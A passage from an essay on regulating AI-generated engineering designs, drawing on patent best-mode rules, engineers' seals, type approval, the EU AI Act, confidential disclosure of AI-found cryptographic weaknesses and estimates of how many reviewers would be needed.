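Delays do more harm when the burden is reversed, because a supplier can't sell a design until it has permission to deploy it, whereas a patent applicant can usually sell the product while waiting. The USPTO's director, John Squires, told Congress that applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for a first decision as of February 2026 (Squires (2026)). A similar wait for brackets would keep good ones out of hospitals for almost two years.

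### A duty without a penalty

American law still requires inventors to disclose the "best mode", the best way they know to carry out the invention. The USPTO's *The Best Mode Requirement* describes this as a safeguard against people who want a patent without full disclosure. In a 1987 case, the inventors of a laser had left out details of their preferred method of brazing, which joins metal parts with a molten filler. Those details were not in the existing literature, and the court held that the inventors had broken the rule.

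A court could once invalidate a patent or refuse to enforce it because of such an omission. In 2011 Congress removed these penalties but kept the duty.

Examiners can still reject an application for failing to disclose the best mode, but the USPTO tells them to assume that the inventor has complied unless there is evidence otherwise. It calls proper rejections "extremely rare" because examiners seldom have the necessary information, which usually emerges in disputes between opposing parties. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* cites a study that found only six appeal board decisions about such rejections between 1981 and 2009. By removing the penalty in court, Congress removed it where people were most likely to discover a violation.

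The complaint behind the change was fair. Most countries have no best-mode rule, so foreign inventors could lose American patents over a requirement they had barely heard of. But the same essay argues that the compromise favours people who ignore the duty. American lawyers would probably continue to obey it out of habit and professional obligation, while foreign applicants could keep their best version secret and perhaps patent it later. The incentive to do so is real, but the essay's prediction was made without data on what applicants did afterwards.

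The draft rule for AI-generated designs requires suppliers to disclose everything they know about how a design works and might fail. Without a penalty, this rule could become as hard to enforce as patent law's best mode requirement. The regulator would need the power to inspect a supplier's records, impose fines and withdraw permission. It should also treat concealment more severely than an oversight. A supplier that forgets to include one test might have to repeat it, but one that deletes six cracked brackets from the results should lose its permission.

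Best mode also depends on what the inventor had in mind on the filing date. If an AI program had generated a safer bracket but no employee had looked at it, leaving it out of the disclosure would not have broken the rule. A deployment rule should therefore cover the program's records as well as the employees' knowledge. Patent applicants do not have to say which version is best or update the disclosure when they find a better one, but a bracket supplier should have to do both and report any failures in service.

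### The engineer's seal

Engineers in the United States and Canada have an older way of making a particular person answer for a design. A licensed engineer signs and seals the plans, and can face discipline if the work is incompetent. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, says this engineer must be active in the work from conception to completion, and that reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

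This fits awkwardly with a bracket that an AI program designed overnight. The NSPE's ethics board considered a similar problem in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer used an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to plan changes to groundwater infrastructure, gave the plans a cursory review and sealed them. The client found that some dimensions did not line up and safety features were missing. The board did not object to the tool itself, but found that the engineer had acted unethically by not keeping control of its output. It encouraged engineers to tell clients when AI plays a large part in the work, but did not require them to.

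The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) is stricter in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. An engineer who uses AI must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions and reproduce the output without AI. If this means finding the same design by hand, no engineer could seal a bracket that a program chose from millions of shapes. A more sensible rule would require the engineer to repeat the calculations showing that the bracket is strong enough. But the guidelines also call for results the engineer can fully understand, which seems to rule out a bracket that nobody can explain.

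PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, takes a more practical approach in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). Engineers must test an AI tool on problems with known answers, learn where it fails and verify its output independently. If they cannot inspect how the tool works, they must review its output more thoroughly. They remain responsible for mistakes in their work, even when the software caused them. They must also keep records and tell clients, regulators or others affected when AI materially influences the work.

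The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, agrees that the licensed engineer stays responsible no matter how a firm uses AI. The details are still unsettled. The NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), an announcement for an October event, says a working group is examining how AI affects engineers' obligations.

A seal gives a competent person a strong reason to be careful, but that person may work for the supplier, and nobody outside has to hear the explanation unless something goes wrong. The client in the groundwater case could see the mistakes on the plans, but a drawing of a bracket wouldn't show a client that it will shake apart at 80 hertz.

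### Type approval and the EU AI Act

When a classification society assesses a design, as one did for the AI-designed wind turbine foundation, outside engineers review the explanation. Under type approval, a manufacturer obtains one approval for a product it will make many times. The society compares the drawings and calculations with its published rules, watches tests on a sample and often inspects the factory. The certificate covers products made to the approved design and usually expires after a few years.

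The manufacturer explains the product to the society in confidence, and buyers may see little more than the certificate. This would suit the pump bracket well, because the society's engineers could keep asking what the rib does until they got a good answer, as they did with the turbine foundation. One drawback is that the manufacturer pays the society and can often choose which one to use. Another is that published rules come largely from experience with familiar designs, so they may not cover how an unfamiliar design fails.

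The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for users. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and override or stop it. A hospital using the pump's crack monitor would therefore need to know which cracks the alarm tends to miss and have somebody trained to respond.

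An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to the monitor. The bracket itself would still fall outside the Act.

| | Engineer's seal | Type approval | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must explain | The engineering decisions | How the product meets the society's rules | The AI system's workings, development, tests and limits |
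| Who receives the explanation | The client, and the licensing board if it investigates | The society's engineers | The authorities; users receive instructions |
| Who checks before use | The engineer who seals the plans | The society | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body |
| Main weakness for the bracket | The engineer may depend on the supplier | The rules may not anticipate its faults | The Act does not cover it |

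For the hospital's bracket, the best arrangement would combine the first two. An engineer at the supplier would seal the file and answer questions about it, and an outside reviewer would decide whether the hospital could use the bracket. The regulator should choose the reviewer, even if the supplier pays.

### Publishing a design or showing it in confidence

Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, but under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the USPTO can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a government agency decides that publication would harm national security. The order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it. The applicant cannot receive a patent in the meantime but can seek compensation. Examiners can still assess the application, so an expert can check a complete disclosure that the public cannot read.

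A bracket supplier has a more ordinary reason to keep a drawing secret, since competitors could copy it. The reviewer can promise confidentiality, as classification societies do, but then fewer people look for mistakes. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults, two who make unrelated mistakes would together miss only 9% (0.3²). Engineers with similar training often overlook the same things, though, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

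Publishing part of the file would help. The public could see the permitted operating range, the test results (including failures), and the reviewers' reasons, but not the exact dimensions. Another engineer could then ask why nobody had tested the bracket at 80 hertz, but would not have the dimensions needed to print a copy.

Secrecy is easier to justify if publication would help someone cause harm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum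 standards, which cover newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

The National Security Agency had already said that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled financial markets. People have to guess how serious a problem is when they know only that it exists.

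In July, by contrast, Anthropic had described two other cryptographic attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other applied to a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use at the time, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

Outsiders can check some attacks more easily than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could confirm the attack on HAWK by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES attack only speeds up a calculation, so it is harder to check. A formal proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

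A laboratory with an attack that recovers keys could satisfy sceptics without revealing its method. An independent cryptographer would generate a new key, keep it secret and challenge the laboratory to find it. Success would show that the attack worked on that key, but not how it worked or which other systems were vulnerable. A few trusted experts would have to see the method to answer those questions.

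The case for withholding the attack is fairly strong here, because people can protect themselves without it if they know which systems to replace and what to use instead. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and many other organisations may take longer. Publishing a working attack now could help attackers before defenders finish the move.

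But secrecy helps only until somebody else finds the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their statement gives no date for publishing the methods. A yearly review, like the renewal of a secrecy order, would at least make someone justify continued secrecy.

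None of this justifies hiding a design from its reviewer. A design that is too dangerous for even a few vetted experts to examine should not be put into service.

### How many reviewers it would take

Patent offices show how large the job of checking disclosures can become. The USPTO had 8,599 examiners in 2024, excluding design patent examiners, and they spent 72.9% of their time examining (USPTO, *Patent Stats*, 2025). It still had about 777,000 applications waiting in April 2026, the lowest number in two years (USPTO, 2026).

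A reviewer of AI-generated designs who spent the same share of a 2,080-hour working year on reviews would review for about 1,516 hours. If suppliers submitted 20,000 designs a year, giving each one the 40 hours planned for the hospital's bracket would take 800,000 hours, or about 528 reviewers. Most of them would be reviewing harmless designs, such as brackets for garden pumps.

The regulator could instead sort designs by hazard and novelty. A design is hazardous if it could cause serious harm before anyone could stop it, and novel if it differs from familiar designs in ways that might affect how it fails. The numbers below are invented.

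| Kind of design | Designs a year | Review | Average hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard, familiar | 14,000 | Automatic checks, plus a 10-hour review of one in 20 | 0.5 | 7,000 |
| Low hazard, new | 3,000 | A short review of the tests and limits | 4 | 12,000 |
| High hazard, familiar | 2,400 | A review of what differs from approved designs | 10 | 24,000 |
| High hazard, new | 600 | Two independent 40-hour reviews | 80 | 48,000 |
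| Total | 20,000 | | | 91,000 |

This would take about 60 reviewers instead of 528, and the most worrying designs would get twice as much attention. The saving depends on sorting the designs correctly. If half of the 2,400 supposedly familiar hazardous designs turned out to be new, reviewing them would take another 84,000 hours, and the regulator would need about 115 reviewers in total.

Ten times as many familiar, low-hazard designs, such as garden brackets, would add only 63,000 hours. AI could easily cause such an increase, given that submissions to the STOC conference roughly doubled in a single year. The regulator could handle this increase more easily than 1,200 hazardous designs in the wrong category.

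Suppliers would have a reason to call a strange bracket familiar, since it would then get one 10-hour review instead of two 40-hour reviews. The regulator should therefore choose the category itself. It could ask the supplier to name the most similar approved design and list every difference. If an engineer could not correctly predict the effects of those differences, the bracket would go into the "new" category, even if it looked ordinary.
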